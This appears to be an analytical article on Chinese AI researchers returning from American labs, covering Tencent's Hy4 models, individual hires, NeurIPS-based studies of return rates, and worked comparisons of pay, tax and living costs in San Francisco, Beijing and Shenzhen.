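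Tencent released the finished Hy4 on November 4, and it was the first of these models that could process images. In Tencent's tests, it beat GLM-5.3 and a smaller DeepSeek model on every task but had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company conceded that Hy4 still trailed the best closed models in research-level mathematics, long programming projects and difficult questions about images. Hy4 did better in independent rankings than its preview had. In a press release, Tencent (2026) said the model ranked second among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first among open models on Agent Arena. Developers have been able to download it since November 20, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

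Two weeks after Hy4, Tencent released Hy4 flash, which uses only 12 billion parameters at a time and is probably the clearest product of Yao's approach. The team tested it on WorkIndex, an internal test of office tasks such as repairing spreadsheets and editing presentations, and measured both the quality and the cost of each finished task. On this test, Hy4 flash costs a twentieth as much per task as Hy4. In a blind test, 85 Tencent employees were nearly as satisfied with it as with Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model.

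Hunyuan has clearly improved since Yao took over, and the timing supports crediting him more than it supports crediting Wu at Seed, because Tencent started the rebuild after appointing Yao. He also had a lot of help. Tencent's capital spending rose 176 percent in a year to 52.8 billion yuan, The News reports. Hy4 preview's attention mechanism draws on published work by DeepSeek and the makers of GLM, and its residual connections use a variant of Hyper-Connections, which Seed introduced. Tencent also hired roughly 30 engineers from Seed, according to ChinaTechNews.

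Yao's responsibilities grew again in July 2026, when Tencent merged its language and multimodal model departments into a single foundation model department under Yao. Multimodal models handle images and other media as well as text. The stated aim was to speed up development and improve cooperation between the teams. Tian Yonglong, the second researcher Tencent recruited from OpenAI, came to lead work on models that combine vision and language.

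Bo Liefeng, who had run the multimodal department, was preparing to leave by November. Pang Tianyu, Hunyuan's chief research scientist and head of reinforcement learning for multimodal models, resigned that month after less than nine months at the company. ChinaTechNews links both exits to the reorganisation but doesn't quote either man on his reasons.

### Zhou Hao

Much less is public about Zhou Hao. He worked on Gemini 3 and Google's Deep Research product at Google DeepMind. Alibaba hired him to lead post-training research for Qwen, according to unnamed sources in KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen*, dated March 5. Other coverage dates his arrival to January 2026. Both dates could be right if he started work before Alibaba gave him the post.

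The job matches his background in reinforcement learning for Gemini. He joined at a difficult time, when both Yu Bowen, whom he replaced, and Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, had just left. Alibaba was also combining its AI units and had committed 380 billion yuan to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

This makes Zhou a slightly ambiguous example for the Financial Times' argument. Alibaba attracted a senior researcher from one of the best American laboratories, but it needed one partly because it was losing its own people. A count of returnees would include his arrival as a gain but omit the two departures. The effect on Qwen depends on whether Zhou is better at the job than Yu was, which is hard to judge from outside.

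### Roger Jiang

Roger Jiang, whose Chinese name is Jiang Xu, worked on two of the projects that led to today's chatbots. One was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. OpenAI then used that model's predictions as the scores for reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's developers used the same approach.

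Jiang later contributed to the human feedback work on GPT-4. He also investigated contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. He left OpenAI in June 2023 and founded Light Robotics in August 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile Shen consulted. The company, called Liangyuan Xinchuang in Chinese, planned to make companion robots for consumers.

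Jiang's profile lists Singapore as the place where he founded Light Robotics, which the feature presents as a Shenzhen start-up. The company had offices in Singapore and Shenzhen, was recruiting in Singapore and already had an engineer in Shanghai, where a company with the same Chinese name had registered that August. As Steve Hsu argues, an office in Shenzhen makes sense for a robot maker that wants to be near suppliers, so having one doesn't show that Jiang had moved there.

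He is also an odd example of China luring someone away from an American laboratory, since no Chinese company hired him and he started his own fourteen months after leaving OpenAI. He is more like the many engineers before him who left a large company, considered their options and set up a business where they could get the parts.

### How the dates fit the headhunters' count

The headhunters' twelve months ran from about April 9, 2025 to April 9, 2026. Two of the four named researchers moved during that time.

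| Researcher | Move | Date | Within the twelve months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Jiang | OpenAI to his own company, Light Robotics | Left June 2023; founded company August 2024 | No |
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind to ByteDance | February 2025 | No, about seven weeks too early |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI to Tencent | Left September 2025; appointment announced December 2025 | Yes |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind to Alibaba | January or March 2026 | Yes |

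Wu moved about fourteen months before the feature, so he just misses the cut-off. His move and the founding of Light Robotics both fall in the previous year, when the headhunters remember placing only a handful of people. ByteDance made its most prominent American hire during this supposedly quiet period, which suggests that the recruiters' numbers are a poor guide to when senior people began to leave. Yao and Zhou fit the dates, but they may not be among the 30 either if Tencent and Alibaba hired them without a recruiter.

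## How many researchers are returning, and how many never left China?

Nobody has counted all the AI researchers who return to China. The one study that followed a group of AI researchers in the United States found that about 10 percent had moved to China six years later. China has gained far more from younger people who earned all their degrees there and stayed.

The headhunters' count of more than 30 moves includes no list of names and no total to compare it with, and the available totals differ widely. The data company Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* cites a figure of 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics.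 Thirty people would be about 0.2 percent of Digital Science's American total and 0.014 percent of Stanford's.

To estimate what share of researchers return to China or never leave, analysts mostly start with NeurIPS authors, because the conference publishes their names and rejects most submissions. They then look up where each author earned their first degree and where they work now. In these studies, a "Chinese-origin" researcher is someone whose first degree is from a university in China, whatever their citizenship.

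### Following the same people

Sheehan and Zhuang took their list of 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States from a 2020 Paulson Institute study of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019. They found that by late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to other countries.

The 87 percent figure is close to the historical stay rate of around 90 percent, so it does not suggest an exodus. But it is imprecise because it covers only 100 people. If they are a random sample, the true share that moved to China is probably between 6 and 17 percent.

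The period is also unusual because the pandemic made it hard to move between the two countries from early 2020, and China didn't fully reopen until 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang compared only two dates, so their data can't show whether the ten left at a steady pace or mostly in the last couple of years. If most left recently, the current rate is higher than the six-year average.

Five of the ten became professors at leading Chinese universities, two founded companies and two took leading posts at large technology companies. Headhunters for ByteDance or Tencent probably played no part in hiring the professors. Those who stayed in the United States also split almost evenly, with 41 at companies, 40 working as professors and 6 still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs.

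The best known of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang write that he returned in 2023 to start the company. Zijing Wu, who wrote the Financial Times feature, gives a different account in The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Wu writes that Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, attracted interest from Apple and several universities, and returned to China. If Wu is right, Yang left as a new graduate rather than from a senior job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but the study counts either move as one departure.

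### Why another study found a much larger rise

In March 2026, The Economist published an analysis of 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and compared the results with data from earlier years. The share of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

The Economist's figure and Sheehan and Zhuang's result can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people for six years, while The Economist took a new sample of researchers who had a paper at the conference that year, so its figure also depends on who joined the field in between.

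Suppose, to take an invented example, that in 2019 there were 100 Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, and 12 of them worked in China. Over the next six years, 9 of the other 88 go home, so 21 now work in China. Meanwhile, another 100 Chinese researchers finish graduate degrees abroad and start publishing, and 35 of them go straight home. Now 56 of the 200 work in China, or 28 percent. The share has more than doubled, even though about nine out of ten of those who were abroad in 2019 are still there.

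A plausible explanation is that new graduates have become much more willing to return, while people with established American careers mostly stay. The returnees The Economist interviewed were early-career researchers, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, which draws on interviews with founders, recruiters and researchers, also describes a more selective return than a simple reversal.

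Part of the rise may come from changes in who publishes. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and that America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. If half of the 88 authors abroad in the example stopped publishing, the share in China would rise from 12 percent to 21 percent without anyone moving. Nobody has measured this effect, but it probably makes 28 percent somewhat too high.

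The Economist's sample also includes foreign degrees from any country outside China. A researcher who returns to China after a doctorate in Britain or Singapore therefore raises the 28 percent figure, even though no American laboratory has lost a researcher.

### The largest count

In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang covered many more people in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, using AI tools to look up 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6 percent worked in China and 34.2 percent in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27.1 percent in China and 46.4 percent in the United States.

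The American share fell while the conference was growing quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, NeurIPS had only 9,617 authors in 2022, of whom the earlier edition of the study tracked 3,153. If the tracked authors are typical of the rest, the number working in the United States roughly doubled in three years, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. The United States fell behind because its pool of researchers grew more slowly than China's.

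Ma and Yang also report that in 2025 China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers and the United States a net gain of 2,145. China's net loss is the number of tracked authors who took their first degree there minus the number who work there now. Of the 10,280 tracked authors, 5,903 took their first degree in China and 4,174, or 40.6 percent, work there, a difference of 1,729. The figure therefore covers moves over whole careers rather than a single year, and someone who left in 1995 counts the same as someone who left last year.

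The study's retention rate for China, which rose from 57 to 69 percent, is based only on the countries of a researcher's first degree and present job, so it doesn't reflect moves in between. Yang Zhilin would count as retained despite his years at Carnegie Mellon. Kaiming He, who is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology according to 凤凰网, would count as lost. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and did his most famous work at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, on the residual networks that nearly all generative AI models now build on.

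### Separating those who returned from those who stayed

The Economist's figures can be used to estimate how many of the "retained" researchers are returnees. In its sample, 68 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2025, almost the same as the Carnegie result.

If all 32 have a foreign graduate degree, they are the 72 percent of foreign-trained authors who haven't returned. The foreign-trained group then numbers 32 ÷ 0.72, or about 44, and the other 12 are the returnees. Twelve is a maximum, because if some of the 32 went abroad without taking a degree there, both the foreign-trained group and the number of returnees are smaller. For 2019, when roughly a third of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China and 12 percent of the foreign-trained had returned, the same method gives a maximum of 9 returnees.

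| Of every 100 authors with a Chinese first degree | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China, with a foreign graduate degree | 9 | 12 |
| Work in China, without a foreign graduate degree | 24 | 56 |
| Work outside China | 67 | 32 |

The number working in China rose by 35 in every 100. Most of that rise comes from people who never took a degree abroad, and returnees account for only about 3 of the 35. The assumption is crude, and it could be less accurate for one year than for the other. But even if three in ten authors without foreign degrees had worked outside China in 2019, and none in 2025, returnees would account for only about 5 of the 35.

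Carnegie's counts imply that about 14,700 authors at NeurIPS 2025 had a first degree from China. If at most 12% of them are returnees with foreign graduate degrees, that is still up to about 1,800 people. They came home over many years and from many countries, so the figure can't be compared directly with the headhunters' 30. It also leaves out returnees who worked abroad but didn't earn a graduate degree there.

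The number of Chinese-origin authors working outside China rose even as the retention rate increased. Scaled up to the whole conference, the number grew from about 1,900 in 2022 to about 4,600 in 2025, while their share of all Chinese-origin authors fell from 43 percent to 31 percent.

All of these estimates depend on NeurIPS. Hindustan Times notes that the sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, and that Ma and Yang needed authors with structured profiles showing their education and current job. Ma and Yang don't think the shortage of industry researchers changes the direction of their results for China and the United States, and they may well be right, since the shift is large. But the shortage is a more serious problem for studying departures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because the sample is especially likely to miss their staff.

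### Does the 30-to-1 ratio count returnees?

The Carnegie study is also the source of a widely quoted 30-to-1 ratio. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one in China "made the opposite journey". A reader could easily take this to mean that 30 Chinese researchers leave for America for every one who comes home.

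The ratio doesn't measure that. For 2022, the Carnegie Endowment gives the comparison as 46 "Chinese-origin in U.S." for every one "U.S.-origin in China". Origin again means the country of the first degree. The 30 are therefore people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States, and the one is a person with an American first degree who works in China. The ratio suits the Straits Times article, which is about how rarely foreigners move to China.

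The ratio counts only American-origin researchers on its Chinese side, so that count leaves out nearly everyone the Financial Times feature is about. Yao Shunyu earned his first degree at Tsinghua, so when he left OpenAI for Tencent, the number of Chinese-origin researchers in America fell by one, but the number of American-origin researchers in China did not change.

That group may still include a few returnees. Someone who grew up in Shanghai, went to college in California and then took a job in Beijing counts as American in origin under this definition.

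The ratio is also based on very few people. About 3,500 of the tracked authors work in the United States. If 35 percent of them have a Chinese first degree, as The Economist found for its own sample, that is roughly 1,230 people, and dividing by the ratio of 30 gives about 40 American-origin researchers in China. In 2022, when the sample was much smaller, there were probably only a dozen or so. The fall from 46 to 30 may be real, but a few more or fewer people in 2022 would have changed it considerably.

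### The students who stay at home

The careers official estimates that the share of Tsinghua engineers applying for American doctorates has fallen from about 50 to 20 percent, which fits the rise in researchers who never leave China. According to The Economist, Tsinghua graduates made up 4 percent of all authors at NeurIPS 2025, compared with 1 percent for graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But Tsinghua graduates were only about 8 percent of the authors with Chinese first degrees, so the official's figures, even if exact, cover a small part of the supply of Chinese-educated researchers.

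A fall in applications also takes years to affect the number of researchers. A student who decided in 2022 to do a doctorate in China may only now be finishing. If Tsinghua's graduates are typical, the share of Chinese researchers who have never left should keep rising for some time, even if applications to American universities recover now.

Some researchers who have stayed in China so far may still leave. The Economist reports that 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Many of the students in China have yet to choose a first job, and some will presumably take one abroad.

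### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the usual example of a team that China trained by itself. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the study by Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the people credited on DeepSeek's papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records which institutions authors belonged to when they published. OpenAlex had these records for 201 of the 223 people. Of those 201, 111 (55 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, while 49 (24 percent) had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

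In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published an update that added two more DeepSeek papers. The number of authors had grown to 356, and of the 271 whose institutions were known, 145 (53.5 percent) had only been at Chinese ones. DeepSeek had expanded a great deal in a year, but the mix of researchers' backgrounds had not changed much.

The update also found that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as evidence that America fails to keep the people it trains. The figure isn't a return rate. Everyone in the sample helped write a paper for a company in Hangzhou, so Chinese researchers who settled in California had almost no chance of being included. A study of the Chinese researchers who wrote OpenAI's papers would be just as misleading, because nearly all of them would have stayed in the United States. Sheehan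 and Zhuang avoided this problem by choosing their 100 people before knowing where they would end up.

Almost 30 percent of DeepSeek's mobile authors ended up somewhere other than China. Some may have been outside collaborators or have left the company. Others are probably different people with the same name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston and the drug company Pfizer, which seem unlikely places to learn how to build language models. Dejian Yang, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1, is listed with a past post at the British branch of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. OpenAlex says that matching names to the right authors is very difficult and that its method isn't perfect.

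Such mistakes attribute foreign careers to people who never had them, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who never left China could be well above 55 percent. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China.

Other errors push the share up. OpenAlex would have no record of a student's year abroad if the student published nothing there. And not all of the authors are researchers. Of the 197 people on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 worked on data annotation (labelling examples for training) and 17 on business and compliance. They probably had less reason to go abroad than the engineers. It seems safe to conclude that DeepSeek trained or hired most of its team within China, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

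### Fewer arrivals in the United States

If more Chinese students stay at home, fewer should move to America. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. So for every 100 who arrived in 2017, only 11 arrived in the latest year, down from about 55 the year before.

The sudden fall could be real, since the United States tightened its immigration rules at about the same time. It could also come partly from the data, if databases are slow to record recent moves. Another year's figures would help to distinguish these explanations. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* that more researchers were still entering the United States than leaving it.

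The figure covers arrivals from every country, and the underlying data may barely include China. The Mainstream reports that the index ranks the United States first, India second with 50,460 researchers and Germany third with 48,520. China ranks well ahead of both India and Germany in the NeurIPS studies, so the index has probably missed most Chinese researchers or excluded them. The figure is therefore decent evidence that America attracts fewer people than it used to, but weak evidence about Chinese researchers.

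The Carnegie study gives a reason for caution about reports of researchers leaving. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Most of them presumably arrived years ago, so a recent drop in arrivals might not show yet. But up to 2025, American AI research was becoming more dependent on people who had studied in China.

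### Are 30 moves a year a lot?

A rough calculation shows how many returns to expect if Chinese researchers now leave at the same rate as Sheehan and Zhuang's group did. It starts from all the authors at NeurIPS 2025 and uses the Carnegie share for those working in the United States and The Economist's share for those with Chinese first degrees:

25,677 authors × 34.2% in the US × 35% Chinese-origin ≈ 3,070 people

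3,070 people × 10% ÷ 6 years ≈ 51 moves to China a year

Even at the old, slow rate, about 30 to 90 people from a pool this large would move to China each year, allowing only for the uncertainty in the 10 percent. More than 30 placements in twelve months would therefore be unremarkable if the two groups were the same.

The headhunters' number looks higher when compared only with moves to industry. Just four of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees clearly went to large companies or founded their own, which would imply about 20 such moves a year. Three recruiters say they arranged more than 30 themselves, and they can't have handled every move. That would suggest departures to industry have sped up.

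But the groups differ in ways that could easily explain the gap. The recruiters' candidates are people companies want to hire, and many may work in laboratories that publish little, so they wouldn't appear among NeurIPS authors. The NeurIPS authors include professors and doctoral students whom a recruiter for Alibaba would have no reason to call. NeurIPS was also much smaller in 2019, and the people who published there then may be more settled, or more attractive to American employers, than the thousands who have started publishing there since. The recruiters count each placement when it happens, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang looked only at where people were at the end of the period, so a short stay like Qiao Siyuan's at ByteDance could appear only in the recruiters' count.

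A better test would repeat Sheehan and Zhuang's method with people from the laboratories. The Economist has already examined the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Looking them up again in a few years would show how many had gone to China, whether or not they had used a headhunter or published a paper.

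## Do top AI researchers earn more in China?

Some top AI researchers probably do earn more in China after adjusting for tax and living costs, but the very best paid still earn more in the United States. The comparison depends mostly on how much of a researcher's pay is stock and what that stock turns out to be worth. It also relies on figures from recruiters, because Chinese AI companies don't publish what they pay researchers.

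### How to compare the pay

Comparing pay in two cities takes three numbers for each:

real pay = gross pay × (1 − tax rate) ÷ local price level

Let the price level in San Francisco be 1. By the World Bank's estimate, 3.5 yuan bought roughly as much in China in 2024 as a dollar did in the United States. The market exchange rate in late 2026 is about 6.7 yuan per dollar, so the Chinese price level is 3.5 ÷ 6.7, or about 0.52. This is only a rough guide to Beijing and Shenzhen because it is based on national averages. Those cities are expensive by Chinese standards, but San Francisco is also expensive by American standards, so the two errors partly cancel.

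Tax seems at first to make little difference. China exempts the first 60,000 yuan a year and taxes the rest at rates that rise from 3 percent to 45 percent on taxable income above 960,000 yuan. A researcher in San Francisco pays up to 37 percent to the federal government and up to 13.3 percent to California.

Shenzhen is much more generous to some people. The city refunds the part of a qualifying person's income tax that exceeds 15 percent of taxable income, as Zhou (2026), in *Last Call*, explains. The finance bureau's official guide, 深圳市财政局's *深圳市粤港澳大湾区个人所得税优惠政策财政补贴申报指南（2026 年）* (2026), limits the refund to 5 million yuan a year and exempts it from tax:

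refund = tax paid − 15% × taxable income, up to 5 million yuan

The scheme runs until the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *China to extend tax relief for overseas talent* (2023).

To get the refund, high earners must also meet the criteria in Shenzhen's official list of high-end talent. They need a job at a research institution or in a favoured industry, plus a credential such as selection for a government talent programme or one of the city's talent cards. They must also count as "overseas" talent, which includes foreign citizens, permanent residents of Hong Kong and returnees with the right to live abroad long term. A returnee with a green card could therefore qualify, but one who had only an H-1B work visa probably couldn't.

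### A mid-level researcher

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI has a cash salary of $465,000, the middle of the $245,000 to $685,000 range for researchers in the company's visa filings (Inc. Russia, 2026). A Chinese company makes a realistic offer of 2.5 million yuan a year, or about $373,000. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (republished in translation by The Business Times) that leading Chinese technology companies offered 2 to 3 million yuan a year for technical management jobs.

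For a single person who takes the standard deduction, income tax comes to about 36 percent in San Francisco and 37 percent in Beijing. Social insurance contributions, which the example leaves out, would take a little more from the American salary. Real pay is then:

San Francisco: $465,000 × (1 − 0.357) ÷ 1 ≈ $299,000

Beijing: $373,000 × (1 − 0.366) ÷ 0.522 ≈ $453,000

The Beijing salary buys about 50 percent more, although it is lower at the market exchange rate. With the Shenzhen refund, tax falls to about 15 percent and real pay rises to $610,000. This supports the recruiters' claim that mid-level researchers feel better off in China.

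But this example leaves out American stock awards, which averaged about $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. A few very large awards probably pull up that average, but about $290,000 of stock a year is enough to cancel the Beijing advantage, and about $600,000 is enough to cancel the Shenzhen one. With the average award, the researcher in San Francisco has real pay of roughly $1.06 million, more than twice as much as in Beijing.

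The Chinese offer may contain stock too. In Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, Max Xiao, who runs the Chinese recruitment firm TTC, said a new PhD can get a package worth 3 million yuan, but that this is unusual and generally isn't all cash. He put most people's annual cash pay at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. If only 500,000 yuan of the offer were cash and the rest never paid out, real pay in Beijing would be about $120,000, well below the San Francisco salary.

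Housing matters less than one might expect. The average rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco is about $4,400 a month, up more than 25 percent in a year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超 230 万英镑，堪比英超球星*. Expansión's *China 'recupera' a sus talentos* (2026) estimates that rents there can be 50 to 70 percent higher than in Beijing. That would put a similar Beijing flat at $2,600 to $2,900, which seems high but is still cheaper than San Francisco.

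Buying a home is harder, since a flat near one of Beijing's best schools can cost as much per square metre as a home in San Francisco. But even if housing cost the same in both cities and the price ratio for everything else stayed at 0.52, the researcher would have to spend about 56 percent of their budget on housing before the advantage disappeared. Household help adds to the advantage because it is mostly labour, which is much cheaper in China.

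### A star

A star researcher with a $10 million package in San Francisco would earn less by accepting a Chinese offer of 20 million yuan, about $3 million. Top researchers' pay has passed $10 million in some cases, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Recruiters say offers below 20 million yuan are no longer competitive for senior DeepSeek researchers considering a move, according to reporting by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, summarised by ChinaTechNews.

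| | Gross pay | Income tax | Real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-level, San Francisco, cash only | $465,000 | 36% | $299,000 |
| Mid-level, Beijing | 2.5 million yuan | 37% | $453,000 |
| Mid-level, Shenzhen with refund | 2.5 million yuan | 15% | $610,000 |
| Star, San Francisco | $10 million | 50% | $5.0 million |
| Star, Beijing | 20 million yuan | 44% | $3.2 million |
| Star, Shenzhen with refund | 20 million yuan | 19% | $4.6 million |

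The star is better off in San Francisco, even with the maximum Shenzhen refund of 5 million yuan. A Beijing company would have to pay about 32 million yuan to match the American package.

The headhunters' claim is more plausible for senior researchers who aren't among the few highest paid. By the same calculation, a 20 million yuan package in Beijing buys as much as about $6.3 million before tax in San Francisco, and 10 million yuan buys as much as about $3.1 million. Many excellent researchers at American companies earn less than that, so the claim could easily be true for this group if Chinese companies really pay these amounts to more than a handful of people.

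The star's result also depends on the value of the American stock. If two-thirds of the $10 million is stock and the Chinese package is worth its full stated value, the star does better in Beijing when the American stock is worth less than about 44 percent of its stated value. With the Shenzhen refund, the threshold is about 87 percent, so a modest fall in the share price would make the Chinese package worth more.

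Stock in the leading American laboratories has been easier to sell than most unlisted stock. Current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. By March 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic bought back or arranged the sale of about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026.

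Employees still face limits on selling their shares. OpenAI has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Under Anthropic's listing documents, certain employees can sell up to 10 percent of their covered holdings from the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. Until employees can sell, they carry the risk that the share price will fall.

The Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba are publicly listed, so their employees can sell shares once they own them outright. Options in a start-up are riskier. Huxiu's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026) warns that when a large company hires a start-up's leading people without buying the start-up, ordinary employees' options may become worthless.

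Purchasing power is also a poor measure of a star's pay, because someone who earns $3 million a year saves most of it, and a share in an American index fund costs the same in Beijing as in San Francisco. At the market exchange rate, the star keeps about $1.7 million after tax in Beijing and $5 million in San Francisco. For someone who plans to save most of their income, or to send children to university abroad, the American package is worth about three times as much.

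### What Chinese companies offer

The best direct evidence about offers to returnees comes from Allen Sun, the headhunter who went to Menlo Park after Meta announced its layoffs. Some of his clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed what candidates earn in Silicon Valley, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in May 2026. If a Beijing company matched the $465,000 salary at the market exchange rate, the researcher could buy about 84 percent more there than in San Francisco.

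Sun knows what salaries his clients have approved, but an approved salary isn't a signed contract, and an offer that matches a researcher's salary may not make up for their stock. A reputation for high offers also helps him get candidates to return his calls.

Recruiters give very different pay figures for similar people. A headhunter quoted by Huxiu said a new PhD from a famous university ordinarily earns 2 to 3 million yuan a year, with 5 to 6 million for better candidates and 8 to 9 million for the best. Xiao calls 3 million unusual. The recruiters may have different clients, but Huxiu also says that the companies haven't confirmed the higher figures.

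 Xiao's account is more credible because he also makes his living from high salaries and has no obvious reason to play them down.

Experienced people earn more. ChinaTechNews, citing recruiters, reports that specialists in pre-training, post-training and computing infrastructure at Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI routinely get 10 million yuan or more a year in cash and equity after three to five years of work. Bidding between Chinese companies helped push up the figure. It covers people who already work in China, so a returnee with similar experience may get more or less.

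People who aren't recruiters support the general picture but not the exact amounts. The founder of an AI start-up said that PhDs from top laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities can earn several million yuan a year in cash, shares and options, according to Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*. Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, explained that one training experiment can cost several million to tens of millions of yuan, so a researcher who prevents a few failed runs can easily cover their own salary.

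The largest offers are the least reliable evidence of what top researchers earn. Wang (2026) noted in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* that UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, offered $18 million for an AI scientist. An offer of that size brings a company publicity even if no one accepts it. The 100 million yuan a year reported for Guo Daya at ByteDance depends on the value of stock options, and Tencent has denied a similar figure for Yao Shunyu.

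Ordinary AI engineers in China earn far less than any of these people. Expansión cites an average from the job platform Zhilian of 20,035 yuan a month, or about $36,000 a year.

### What American laboratories pay

The American evidence is better because some of it comes from mandatory company filings. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and reported about $116.6 million in wages and $225.1 million in stock, according to Infobae. That is about $3.1 million per person, more than double the year before. The total includes sales and marketing staff, so the researchers probably average more. But the stock figure is an accounting cost, and employees may receive much more or much less.

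Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee per month, or at least $1.2 million a year, across the whole company. The company's visa filings list salaries for technical staff from $133,952 to $1.38 million before bonuses and stock, according to Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore, filings show*. The range is wide partly because the same job title covers new researchers and senior executives.

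Meta's 2025 offers are much better known, but their size is much less certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his employees $100 million bonuses and that none had yet accepted. Huxiu reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers, while Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined different kinds of pay. Both sides could be right if the packages were worth $100 million over several years.

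According to a more recent leak reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *Career* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gets a base salary of $1 million, plus bonuses and equity worth up to $150 million over five years. At the maximum, that is about $31 million a year. But Wang co-founded Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake, so his package is weak evidence of what the company would pay a researcher.

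In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had an offer of $40 million in stock over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) attributes the offer to Anthropic in its headline. The claim is hearsay and deserves no more weight than the most extreme Chinese figures.

Very high pay doesn't always keep researchers. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to one count that Huxiu cites.

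### Government money

China's national and city governments also provide money. The national government made overseas recruitment a priority with its Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, and cities followed with their own schemes, including Shenzhen's Peacock Plan, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*.

Mint reports that Shenzhen now advertises more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees. For the mid-level researcher in the example, that would equal about three years of take-home pay in Beijing at the market exchange rate. One Shanghai district offers a living allowance of up to nearly $300,000, and start-ups there can get free or cheap offices. These sums could be decisive for a mid-level researcher or a founder, but they are small next to a star's salary.

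The advertised amounts are maximums, and returnees can't always add them together. For the 2024 tax year, Shenzhen subtracted other talent awards from the tax refund, according to EyeShenzhen (2025). The mid-level researcher's refund would be about 550,000 yuan, so under that rule an award of the same size would reduce it to zero.

Shanghai's Pudong district offers top young scientists up to about $14.7 million, but this money is for research projects, not personal income. It may still attract a professor who has trouble getting grants in America. Universities and institutes also compete on salary. A Beijing geologist told Ling he had heard of postdoctoral offers approaching $100,000 a year for three years, at least double the usual rate. These would be a large pay cut for someone at OpenAI.

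### What would settle the claim?

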